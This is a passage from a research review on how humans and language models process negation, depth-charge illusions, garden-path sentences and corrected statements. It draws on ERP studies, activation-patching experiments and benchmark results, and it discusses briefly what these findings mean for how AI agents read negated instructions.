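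Later studies disagree about how much a natural context helps. In Palaz, Rhodes and Hestvik's *Informative use of "not" is N400‐blind* (2020), participants guessed the meanings of made-up words. The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* explains that negation is highly informative in such a task because guesses can be wrong. Even so, negation did not affect the N400 to statements such as "A hammer is not a bird". Haase and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of word associations by using two similar professions, as in "George Clooney is not an actor" and "George Clooney is not a singer". The N400 was slightly larger for true negated sentences than for false ones, but the difference was not significant.

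Giving readers the negation earlier doesn't seem to be enough either. Haase and colleagues describe experiments by Dudschig and colleagues (2019) that compared "Zebras are not stripy" with "It is not true that zebras are stripy". With both wordings, the N400 depended on the content being negated and was larger for ladybirds than for zebras. A reader who meets a qualifier first may therefore not automatically apply it to everything that follows.

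### What divides the two camps

Researchers disagree partly about how to interpret an N400 that is the same with or without a negation. If the N400 changes with the negation, the reader must have used the negation by then. If it doesn't change, the reader may not have used the negation yet, or may have used it but still been unable to predict the next word. For example, almost any noun would make "A robin is not a" true, while only a few would make "A robin is a" true.

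Spychalska, Haase and Werning (2025), in *To predict or not to predict*, separated the effects of predictability and negation in five experiments with pictures and sentences by varying how many ways each context allowed the sentence to continue. With or without a negation, false sentences produced larger N400s than true ones when the context strongly suggested one continuation, and true sentences produced the larger N400s when it did not. The pattern that Fischler and colleagues found for "not" can therefore appear in sentences without a negation. Negation also had its own effect, a long-lasting positive voltage in all five experiments, which Spychalska and colleagues attribute to suppressing unwanted content.

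This helps reconcile Palaz and colleagues' result with Nieuwland and Kuperberg's. Learning that a guess is wrong is informative, but leaves too many possibilities for any one word to be predictable. "Scuba-diving isn't very" narrows the possibilities much more, especially after a mention of proper equipment.

Farshchi and Paradis (2025), in *Predictability effects in the processing of negation*, used stories that made a negated word highly predictable. In one, a patient is in a deep sleep after an operation, and the last sentence says that he "was not…". The N400 was smallest for the expected ending, "awake", larger for the less expected "responding", and largest for the nonsensical "commercial". They conclude that readers can apply negation immediately in such contexts. But "awake" is also closer in meaning to the rest of a story about sleep, which weakens this evidence. In an earlier presentation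 of the work, *Modulation of ERP responses by predictability of information in negated contexts* (2024), they acknowledged that the design could not show whether readers had applied the negation.

A follow-up, *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts* (Farshchi, 2026), provides a better test by comparing "the patient was not awake" with "the patient was not asleep". Both adjectives fit the topic equally well, and a reader who missed the "not" would expect "asleep". In preliminary data from 15 people, "asleep" produced the larger N400, so the negation seems to have reversed what readers expected. If the full sample confirms this, it will be hard to maintain that negation is always processed too late to affect the next content word.

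It would not refute every version of the two-step account. *What is the role of pragmatic support in negation processing?* (Souza Filho, Burger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a helpful context might make both steps easier. The rival view is that readers in such a context skip the affirmed content. To decide between these views, researchers need a measure that detects whether readers represent the affirmed content, even briefly. The N400 only shows whether the negation has changed readers' expectations by a certain moment.

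*A 'no' with a trace of 'yes'*, a study that tracked people's mouse movements, offers another possible explanation. It attributes the difficulty of negation to a conflict between what individual words and phrases bring to mind and what the negative sentence means. For example, "ghost" can bring a ghost to mind even if the reader never believes that one is there. This explanation is closer to a strong prior answer competing with the qualifier than to early commitment.

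### A sentence that people understand backwards

People may be slow to process a single "not", but they usually get the meaning right. They do much worse with "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most take it to mean that we should never ignore a head injury, however trivial, but it literally means that we may ignore every head injury.

The word "too" contains a hidden negation. If Alice is too old to drive, her age is past the point at which driving is acceptable, so she shouldn't drive. In the same way, an injury that is "too trivial to be ignored" would be so trivial that we shouldn't ignore it. That is already backwards, since triviality is normally a reason to ignore something. Write t(x) for how trivial an injury x is, and θ for the limit above which ignoring it would be wrong. Then "x is too trivial to be ignored" means

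t(x) > θ.

"No head injury" denies this for every injury:

there is no x such that t(x) > θ.

No injury is so trivial that it can't be ignored. The same reasoning gives "No missile is too small to be banned" its ordinary meaning, that we may ban every missile, however small. People rarely misread that sentence, because its literal meaning makes sense.

Psychologists call the sentence about head injuries a depth charge, possibly because readers notice its oddity only some time after reading it. *Quadruplex Negatio Invertit?* (Paape, Vasishth and von der Malsburg, 2020) describes the illusion as the strongest and most persistent linguistic illusion known. *When Transformer models are more compositional than humans* (Paape, 2023) reports that when people have to finish "No head injury is too trivial to be…", about 80% of their endings are "ignored" or something similar. With "some" in place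 of "no", the illusion rate falls to about 10%.

Because people supply "ignored" themselves, they must make the mistake before they reach the last verb. The last word seems to confirm the first reading, unlike the end of a garden-path sentence, so readers see no reason to reconsider. The illusion is therefore better evidence of shallow reading than of a failure to revise.

### Three explanations of the illusion

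According to the shallow-processing explanation, readers recognise the negative words without working out how they combine. They might assume that "no" negates "ignored", which gives a sensible result. Paape and colleagues found that people with better working memory, who should be able to keep track of more negatives, slowed down at the adjective and the final verb but were no less likely to experience the illusion. Simple memory overload is therefore an unlikely cause, though readers might still take a shortcut that they have the capacity to avoid.

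Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023), in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, use the noisy-channel account to propose that readers correct a probable slip, inferring that the writer meant "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored". That sentence is sensible and differs only in having "so… as to" instead of "too… to". "Too… to" is also more common, with 8,828 instances against 500 in a large collection of American English, and speakers tend to replace rare forms with common ones.

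The researchers tested this in four steps, first asking people to rate how much sense sentences made on a scale from 1 to 7. Depth charges averaged 4.54, compared with 3.17 for "Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored" and 5.70 for the sensible "Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored". They then found that depth charges seemed more sensible when people agreed more strongly with the meaning the writer probably intended.

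Next, they asked people to rate how likely a fast speaker would be to make various errors. People rated saying "too… to" instead of "so… as to" at 5.24 out of 7, and the reverse at 4.52. In the last experiment, people gave more non-literal answers about depth charge sentences than about sentences containing the less likely error, such as "No head injury is so trivial as to be treated". Across individual sentences, estimates that combined the plausibility of the intended meaning with the likelihood of the error correlated with non-literal answers at 0.38.

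These results support the correction account, but the correlation is modest, and the error rates come from people's guesses about slips rather than recorded speech. Zhang and colleagues also report a finding that favours shallow processing. People gave more non-literal interpretations of sentences with several negations even when the literal meaning was plausible, so there was nothing obvious to correct. Zhang and colleagues say the most important limitation of their account is that it doesn't explain negation.

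The remaining explanation is that "No X is too Y to Z" is a stored idiom, in which the last verb is negated whatever the individual words imply. Cook and Stevenson (2010) and Fortuin (2014) defend versions of this view. It explains why the illusion often persists after someone explains the grammar, since knowing the literal meaning of an idiom doesn't change what people use it to say. Such sentences also appear in real texts, but this is weaker support, because they would appear there too if they were a common mistake. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody has found independent evidence for the reversed meaning of "too… to" in sentences without negation.

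All three explanations predict that people will misread the sentence more often when the non-literal meaning is plausible, so researchers have struggled to tell them apart in experiments on people.

### Do language models have the same illusion?

Paape's 2023 study tested Jurassic-1-Jumbo, RoBERTa and two versions of GPT-3 on 32 depth charge sentences. All four models gave "ignored" a higher probability after "No head injury is too trivial to be" than after the version with "some", as people do. But they also produced many literal endings. RoBERTa gave "addressed" a probability of 14% and "treated" 9%, against 5% for "ignored". The models also produced nonsense in the control sentences, so their literal endings are weak evidence that they computed the literal meaning.

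*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) compared depth charges with an illusion involving "ever". "Ever" is a negative polarity item (NPI), a word that normally needs a negation in the right part of the sentence. "No shareholders that the executives misled have ever filed a suit" is grammatical. "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit" is ungrammatical because the "no" is inside the clause about the executives, but people sometimes accept it. The language models tested resembled people more closely on this NPI illusion than on depth charges.

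These early studies relied partly on the probability of a single chosen word. That probability can fall because a model spreads its predictions over more words, even if the balance between positive and negative endings stays the same. Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, therefore measured whole groups of endings. He tested models from the Pythia family, which all learned from the same text, at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

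For each sentence beginning, Paape collected the 50 most likely continuations of three tokens and sorted them into negative and positive ones. For depth charges, "missed" and "ignored" counted as negative and "noticed" as positive. For the NPI sentences, a continuation counted as negative if it contained a word such as "ever" without a negation of its own. The score was the difference

Δ = log Σ p(negative continuations) − log Σ p(positive continuations),

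so a higher score means more negative endings. Paape used 64 sets of depth-charge beginnings, each in eight versions. Most were controls to check whether a model could handle negation and words like "too" at all.

| Beginning | Literal type of ending | Trend in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| No detail is too small to be… | noticed | Towards "ignored" |
| This detail is too small to be… | noticed | Towards "noticed" |
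| This detail is not too small to be… | noticed | Towards "ignored" |
| This detail is too small and should be… | ignored | Towards "ignored" |
| This detail is too small and should not be… | noticed | Towards "noticed" |
| Very small details can simply be… | ignored | Towards "ignored" |
| Very small details should usually be… | ignored | Towards "ignored" |
| Very small details should usually not be… | noticeable | Towards "noticeable" |

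Larger models handled six of the eight versions better, but they were further from the literal answer on the depth-charge sentence. Their scores for that sentence ended up between those for the positive and negative controls, whereas people's answers are overwhelmingly negative. The 12-billion-parameter model may show the start of a reversal, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

The NPI illusion showed the opposite pattern. Paape tested 72 sets of sentences with "no" at the start, with "no" inside the clause about the executives, and without "no". The smallest model produced more words like "ever" when "no" was inside the clause than when it was at the start, apparently because the inner "no" was closer to the end. The next larger models showed the same illusion as people. They produced fewer such words with the inner "no" than with the correctly placed "no" at the start, but more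 than without "no". This illusion shrank as the models grew, and the largest model didn't show it.

The contrast shows that larger models don't always handle negation better, and that a literal answer can come from a very shallow process. A small model can reach "noticed" by ignoring "No" and completing "too small to be", because the literal ending happens to be the same with or without "No". A larger model that takes "No" into account but combines it wrongly will then look worse.

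Paape argues that the results are evidence against rational correction as a necessary cause, because models that only predict the next word show both illusions but cannot plausibly reason about a speaker's slips. This argument is only partly convincing, because the text these models learn from contains people's slips. A model could therefore learn which sentences people tend to write by mistake without reasoning about anyone's intentions.

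The idiom explanation fits the growth of the depth-charge illusion with model size, since a larger model has more room to store a rare expression. It also explains why the NPI illusion behaves differently, because nobody has proposed a stored idiom for it. But larger models also made errors on "This detail is not too small to be…", which doesn't have the idiom's form. And when Paape tracked the 1.4-billion-parameter model during training, its results for depth-charge sentences stayed close to those for the positive controls, although the idiom explanation predicts that a model learns the reversed meaning as it sees more text. Paape suggests that similar expressions interfere with one another, which combines parts of all three explanations.

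### From completing sentences to following instructions

Pythia models are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. If people usually write "ignored" after "No head injury is too trivial to be", a base model that predicts "ignored" is doing what it was trained to do. An assistant with the same sentence in its instructions has to work out how to act on it.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, came closer to testing this by asking direct questions. After "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", they asked, "Can you ignore head injuries?" and counted "yes", the literal answer, as correct. People who saw the sentences one word at a time answered correctly in 28% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 83%, o3 in 64% and GPT-4.1 in 63%, with GPT-5 and o3 set to low reasoning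 effort. High effort raised o3's score by 8 points and lowered GPT-5's by 1.

These 2025 models read depth-charge sentences more literally than people do, but their scores should be interpreted cautiously because a model could get 50% by guessing. The question also mixes what the sentence says with what is true. A model might answer "no" because it misread the sentence, or because it answered from prior knowledge that ignoring a head injury is dangerous.

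The literal reading of an instruction may be the wrong one. If an engineer tells an agent, "No alert is too minor to be ignored," the sentence literally permits the agent to ignore every alert, but the engineer almost certainly wants it to deal with all of them. An agent that does so has followed the instruction as intended, whether it corrected the engineer's slip, recognised an idiom or never combined the negatives.

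Stacked negatives can therefore make a paired test misleading. Changing "ignored" to "escalated" reverses the literal meaning of the engineer's sentence but probably not the intention, so a model that behaves identically in both cases may have understood both sentences. A fairer test would use an order that someone could mean literally, such as "No backup is too recent to be deleted" from a user who is clearing a disk. A model that attaches "no" to "deleted" will protect the backups, which contradicts both the wording and the user's wishes. In real instructions, "Escalate every alert, however minor" avoids the problem.

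## Do language models keep a reading that later words rule out?

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", nothing before "ran" contradicts the reading in which the man hunts the deer. A causal model cannot revise its states for "the deer" when it reaches "ran", so only the states for "ran" and the words after it can represent the correct reading. The model can use either set of states when it processes later text, so the wrong reading may or may not continue to influence it.

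Ding measured that influence in 24 open models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, using a method that van Gompel and colleagues had used on people. A model reads a garden-path sentence and then the start of an unrelated sentence, such as "While the nurse washed". If the wrong reading still has an effect, the model should be more likely to give "washed" an object, because the wrong reading gave "hunted" one.

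### Measuring what the wrong reading leaves behind

For each new sentence, Ding compared the probabilities of two strings containing the same words:

L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby").

In one string the nurse washes the baby, and in the other a comma ends the clause before "the baby". A higher L means the model leans more towards the object reading. The two sentences in a pair shared no content words, so repeated vocabulary couldn't raise L.

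A garden-path sentence also lacks a comma where most writers would put one, and a model might learn that this writer leaves commas out. Ding used four versions of each sentence to separate the two effects.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
| Garden path prevented by a comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Verb that can't take an object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
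| The same verb with a comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

Ding calls the effect of the abandoned reading the residue and calculates it as

A = (L after "hunted" − L after "slept") − (L after "hunted," − L after "slept,").

The punctuation is the same within each bracket, and subtracting one bracket from the other removes the general difference between the verbs. For example, if the four averages in the formula were −1.0, −2.0, −2.3 and −2.6, in that order, the residue would be (−1.0 + 2.0) − (−2.3 + 2.6) = 0.7.

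The actual average was 0.72 nats (natural-log units), which roughly doubles the odds of an object. The residue was 76% as large as the effect of Ding's comparison sentence, "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man really does hunt the deer. It was positive in all 22 models that took part in every priming experiment, though in one, Pythia-160M, it was too small to distinguish from zero. It was also positive in every model on 48 sets of sentences that Ding had held back until the analysis was final, though the median was only 0.36 nats.

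Two more controls narrow down the cause. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" also lacks the comma, but "they" can't be an object. The garden path still had an effect of 0.47 nats compared with this version, so about two thirds of the residue depends on a noun that could have been the object. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the string "hunted the deer", but the grammar rules out reading the deer as the object. Its effect was typically 12% of the residue, but it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. In some models, then, the sequence of words alone has a considerable effect.

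Ding also had 12 models write their own continuations. The residue raised the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5 percentage points, and the effect was in the expected direction in 11 of the 12 models. The abandoned reading therefore has a modest effect on what models write.

### Where later text finds the wrong reading

To find the source of the residue, Ding used activation patching in nine models. At every layer, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the garden-path sentence with the states of the same words from the version with a comma, where the deer is already the subject. The model then processed the new sentence using these replacements and the original states for everything else. In a separate test, Ding kept the original states for "the deer" and replaced those for "ran into the woods" with states recomputed as if the deer had been the subject from the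 start. Because the replacements might also carry information about the comma, Ding made the same replacements in the "slept" sentences and subtracted their effect.

| Model | Residue left after replacing "the deer" | Residue left after replacing "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 50% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 134% |
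| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% |

In the two largest models, replacing the states of "the deer" removed almost all of the residue, although up to 22% could remain within the margin of error. Replacing the later states did not remove it. The wrong reading therefore persists mainly in states that the model computed before the clash, as expected from the argument about causal attention.

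Patching can also disrupt a model by inserting states from another text. Ding checked for this by patching in the states of "the deer" from a copy of the garden-path sentence preceded by "It was a quiet morning." The deer still appeared to be the object in that copy, and 70 to 111% of the residue remained after patching. So the change of reading, rather than the replacement itself, removes the residue.

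In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing the states only in the upper half of the layers had no effect, so the wrong reading must reach later text from the lower half. The form the reading takes is less clear. A simple classifier could tell from the states whether a noun was a subject or an object with at least 96% accuracy. But when Ding shifted the states towards "subject" along a single direction, only three of seven models lost more of the residue than they did under random shifts.

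### The correct reading has an effect as well

Ding's other measure was the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". A model that takes the baby as the object of "washed" should assign "cried" high surprisal. On this measure the residue averaged only 0.05 nats. It was reliably positive in five models and reliably negative in four, so in those four a garden-path sentence made the model less likely to misread the next one.

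Ding attributes this to adaptation: the model adjusts its expectations towards the structure that turned out to be correct. The more surprising "ran" was to a model, the less the model expected an object in the next sentence. This held in 21 of 22 models. Ding then kept each sentence the same up to "the deer" and varied only the ending, so that the wrong reading was equally strong each time. More surprising endings produced more adaptation in the three models where the earlier comparison had shown this relation, and had almost no effect in two where it hadn't.

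Adaptation also appears in the text models write. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of their continuations were also garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4% after the version with a comma. These continuations copy the correct structure, in which the verb has no object. They were so common in Llama-3.1-70B that its share of continuations with an object was 17.6 percentage points lower after garden-path sentences than after sentences with a comma. When Ding excluded these copies, the share was higher after garden-path sentences in all 12 models.

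A model that hadn't processed the end of the sentence wouldn't adapt to it. The later states carry the correct reading while the earlier ones carry the wrong one, and they have opposite effects on later text. This probably also explains why the residue nearly doubled in the largest models when Ding replaced the later states, since the replacement removed the adaptation that had been offsetting the residue.

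### Statements that the text corrects

Unlike a garden-path sentence, a correction explicitly marks the first reading as wrong. Ding wrote 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how models would continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". Mentioning Thursday at all might make the word more likely, so the control text began by placing a dinner on Thursday instead of the meeting.

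In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement raised the log-odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by 0.6 to 2.3 nats compared with the control, which multiplies the odds by roughly two to ten. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correction pushed the model away from Thursday.

Ding then blocked attention between parts of the text to trace how the old value reached the answer. In six models, the old value's pull on the answer remained when only the answer couldn't attend to the withdrawn statement, but disappeared when none of the later words could. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through the words in between, which included the correction. In the other three models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the pull fell by at least half when the answer couldn't attend to the withdrawn statement, so these models seem to read the old value directly from it.

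Another test counts against explaining the pull by early commitment. Ding replaced the states of the withdrawn statement with states from a text that had "Mistake:" before the statement, so the model had computed them after a warning that the statement was wrong. At least 72% of the pull remained in every model, which Ding had not predicted. With "the deer", the trouble arises because the model computes the states before the later words appear, but a withdrawn statement keeps its pull even when the warning comes first.

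A pull can also be too weak to produce a wrong answer. If "Monday" were 20 times as likely as "Thursday" in the control text, a pull of 1.6 nats would still leave "Monday" four times as likely. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers directly. They changed the value of a variable several times and asked for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on equally long texts without changes, but made more errors as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) found the same kind of error and reported that telling models to ignore earlier input helped only a little.

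These errors don't look much like attachment to a first reading, however. Guo and colleagues found that when models returned an old value, they tended to return the most recent old value, not the first. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a bias towards the earliest values across 39 models, but it compares how well models recall the first and latest values. A model can recall the first value well without giving it when asked for the latest.

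Guo and colleagues also found that the models had encoded the update. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a simple classifier applied to its final state still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. Patching showed that the late layers determined which value the model gave, even though the old value came from early in the text.

Newer models also fail on harder versions of the task. With logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the current state in nine of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. These logs move items between slots, so a model has to work out the current state step by step and can fail without keeping an old value.

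Models can also give up an answer too readily. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose whichever candidate had priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the statement that gave the model's choice priority. The models correctly changed their answer in 93.1% of cases where another candidate had the highest score, but kept it in only 46.7% of cases where their original choice did. Having the models write a brief explanation before answering raised the second figure to 74.5%. The imbalance was reversed in a test of tracking changes in a story, so models have no general tendency to keep or to drop their first conclusion.

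### What models answer about garden-path sentences

The most familiar evidence comes from asking models a question that Christianson and colleagues asked students: "Did the man hunt the deer?" Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, put such questions to people and to models from five families. People answered 37.0% correctly, while o1-preview, the best model at the time, averaged 78%.

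They also removed the garden path by reordering the sentences, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". The table gives the average probability that three of the models assigned to the correct answer, "no". It separates verbs like "hunted" from verbs like "washed", which rule out a "yes" when they have no object.

| Model | "Hunted", garden path | "Hunted", reordered | "Washed", garden path | "Washed", reordered |
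|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.7% | 15.7% | 22.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 12.1% | 38.4% | 70.8% |
| o1-preview | 68.0% | 43.6% | 91.7% | 99.2% |

For "hunted", reordering hardly helped GPT-4 and made the other two models worse, so the errors there can't come mainly from the garden path. As with people, ordinary inference more likely causes them, and the answer to the question is strictly "not necessarily". Verbs like "washed" provide much better evidence, since reordering raised GPT-4's score by 60 percentage points, though the difference for o1-preview was only 7.5 points.

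The question could also suggest the wrong reading, so Amouyal and colleagues had models split each sentence into two simple ones. The correct split for the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Every model they scored did worse on garden-path sentences than on the reordered ones, and almost all got more than 90% of the reordered sentences right.

In their later study of seven difficult structures, Amouyal and colleagues found that GPT-5 with low reasoning effort scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the other structures. It scored 32% on sentences like the one about the deer, but this is again weak evidence about garden paths because it scored only 27% on the reordered versions. A clearer case is "The chef hired last month worked overtime", followed by "Did the chef hire someone?" GPT-5 answered correctly in 65% of cases, compared with 98% when the sentence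 included "which was hired".

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score on the chef sentences by 29 points and on the deer sentences by 55. A strong model can therefore often recover from the misreading by working through the sentence before answering. Smaller models didn't reliably benefit, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 27 points on the deer sentences when it reasoned first.

### Do wrong answers come from the leftover reading?

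Ding tested whether models answer "yes" because their states for "the deer" still carry the wrong reading. The sentences that left the most residue of that reading did not produce the most wrong answers. In the ten models that could answer simple control questions, the correlation across sentences ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, although both measures were reliable enough to reveal a strong relation if there were one.

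Hanna and Mueller (2024) offer a possible reason in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's states down into features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as the object of a verb. In the small model Pythia-70m, ambiguous beginnings such as "After the politician signed the bill" activated features for both readings at once. Turning the subject features up and the object features off reversed the model's preference between the readings, which shows that these features affected its predictions.

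To study how a model answers questions, they used the larger Gemma-2-2b, because Pythia-70m couldn't answer them. Gemma-2-2b got 70.9% right on one type of garden path and 83.3% on another. But the features behind its answers overlapped with those behind its predictions while reading by only 0.2% and 0% respectively, and changing the subject and object features hardly affected the answers. Many of the features that did matter simply favoured "Yes" or "No", such as one that responds to phrases like "Of course".

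Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model neither repaired its first analysis nor built a new one to answer the question. Their method finds only part of the computation, and the features they identified for reading reproduced Pythia-70m's behaviour poorly. Even so, their result and Ding's suggest that a wrong answer to a comprehension question is poor evidence about what remains in the early states.

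Because researchers found features for both readings, "commitment" must mean giving one reading too much weight rather than discarding every alternative. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether a stricter kind of commitment would make models behave more like people. One type of garden-path sentence slows readers by more than 300 milliseconds, but GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds. The researchers used models that build explicit sentence structures and limited the number of structures a model could keep at once, from 1,000 down to one. Keeping fewer increased the predicted delay, but it stayed far below the human delay even when the researchers removed every structure consistent with the correct reading.

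Causal attention isn't necessary for misreading. BERT, an older model, uses words on both sides at every position, so its states for "the deer" can reflect the later word "ran". According to Amouyal and colleagues, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found that BERT still misinterprets garden-path sentences, although its errors differ from people's.

### From garden paths to instructions

Ding's patching experiment shows that states from before a clash can preserve a wrong reading and influence later text, as early commitment in the text requires. The evidence has limits, some of which Ding points out. The sentences were all in English, and the models were all open, with at most 70 billion parameters. Ding chose the formula for the residue after seeing results from two models, so the replication on new sentences matters.

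Several predictions also failed. Garden paths such as "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book" left a small residue, but neither the strength of the wrong reading nor the surprise at its failure had the predicted effect on surprisal. Ding also tried to strengthen the wrong reading by adding context, such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn." The added context didn't make any of the 11 models predict an object consistently enough to meet the standard set in advance for the experiment to count. The finding that stronger first readings leave a larger residue therefore rests on differences between sentences, not on an experiment that successfully varied the strength of the reading.

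Applying this result to instructions assumes that later text relies too heavily on an incomplete early reading, as it does on a wrong one. No experiment here tested that assumption. The states of "the deer" carry a role that turns out to be wrong, whereas the early states in the merger example carry an order that is correct but incomplete, so the model has to combine it with the condition but doesn't have to undo anything. The corrected statements are closer to instructions in this respect, and giving their early states the missing warning made little difference.

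Doubling the odds of a mistake raises a 1% risk of sending the merger email to about 2%, but raises a 50% risk to about 67%. A leftover reading with an effect the size Ding measured could therefore determine whether the model sends the email when it is already close to doing so. That effect can't by itself explain why a model that would otherwise almost always hold the email back sends it most of the time.

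## How often do models miss a negation, and where in the computation is it lost?

In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the "not" comes early enough to affect the model's states for "the capital of Spain", whereas a correction after a statement comes too late to affect the states for that statement. A model that still answers "Madrid" may have failed to process the "not", or may have processed it and still ranked "Madrid" highest. Counting wrong answers can't distinguish these possibilities, and until recently most studies of negation in language models did little more than count them. Three studies from 2026 also trace the negation through the layers.

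### Tests before 2025

Early tests used models that fill in a blank. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added negations to tens of thousands of simple statements. The larger of two BERT models completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the largest set of facts, its top prediction was the same with and without the negation in 45% of cases, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, another model of the time.

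BERT could learn negation when its training required it. Kassner and Schütze trained a new copy on artificial sentences, half of them negated, and it correctly completed about 20% of the sentences it hadn't seen. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it made no mistakes. They suspect that ordinary text contains too few negated sentences for a model to learn negation just by predicting words.

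*What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT on sentences like those about robins that Fischler and colleagues had given to people. BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence ("A robin is a bird") and in none of the negated ones. It did far better on a small set of more natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very…", and the larger version of BERT got all of them right. People also handle natural negations better, but the paper attributes BERT's success to how often such statements appear in its training text.

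*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on tasks from nine datasets, using one prompt that asked for a correct answer and another that asked for an incorrect one. Larger models did better on the ordinary prompts but worse on the reversed ones. Their average over the two stayed near 50%, as if both prompts asked for the same thing. Three 13-year-olds who tried some of the tasks averaged about 31 percentage points more than the best method for improving the models. Most of the reversed prompts used a word like "incorrect" or "unnatural" rather than "not", so they tested reversed instructions more than negation itself.

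*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes a test that uses sentences containing "not". In one question, the model must complete "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog" or "pigeon". Small models guessed at random, while larger ones in many model families did worse than chance.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain this decline by separating two skills. Models get steadily better at answering ordinary questions as they grow, but they start to distinguish negated questions from ordinary ones only at a certain size, and then improve quickly. A simplified formula shows the effect on two-choice questions. If a model knows the ordinary answer with probability q and takes the negation into account with probability u, then

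accuracy on negated questions = u·q + (1 − u)(1 − q).

A model that always misses the negation (u = 0) scores 40% if q is 0.6 but only 10% if q is 0.9, because it then knows more of the answers that the negation rules out. If u also rises to 0.9, accuracy jumps to 82%. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger prompts and further training made accuracy jump at smaller model sizes. When the models saw worked examples and reasoned step by step, accuracy rose with size in all four families.

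*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that GPT-3 and similar models were insensitive to negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), only training models to follow instructions reduced this insensitivity. The problem might therefore have disappeared in today's assistants, which all receive such training.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

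Yoon and colleagues show that it has not. They built pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks: two about facts, two that require reasoning from a text, and two about images. The questions in each pair matched except that one was negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After filtering, they had 105,048 pairs and kept about half for testing.

| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Same answer after negation (of those correct) |
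|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

In the Gemma family, larger models now repeat the old answer less often than smaller ones, which reverses the older trend. The two commercial models still gave the old answer in 52% and 40% of cases. When models changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, 87 to 98% of the time.

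Models repeated an answer more often when they had been confident in it, as the strong-prior explanation predicts. This fits poorly with any view that knowing the answer helps a model exclude it. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. For example, if a model tends to say "Paris" whenever it is asked which city is not a country's capital, it will be right when the country is Spain but wrong when it is France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was their favourite. Part of this difference may come from how favourites are counted, because each repeated answer adds to that answer's count and can make it the favourite.

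### From the "not" to the answer

Yoon and colleagues studied how a successful negation works, mainly in Gemma 3-12B, which has 48 layers. They took cases where the model had changed its answer and replaced the information that attention carried between particular words with the corresponding information from the other question in the pair. They then measured how far each swap moved the balance between the old and new answers, with 100% meaning that the swap reversed the whole effect of the negation.

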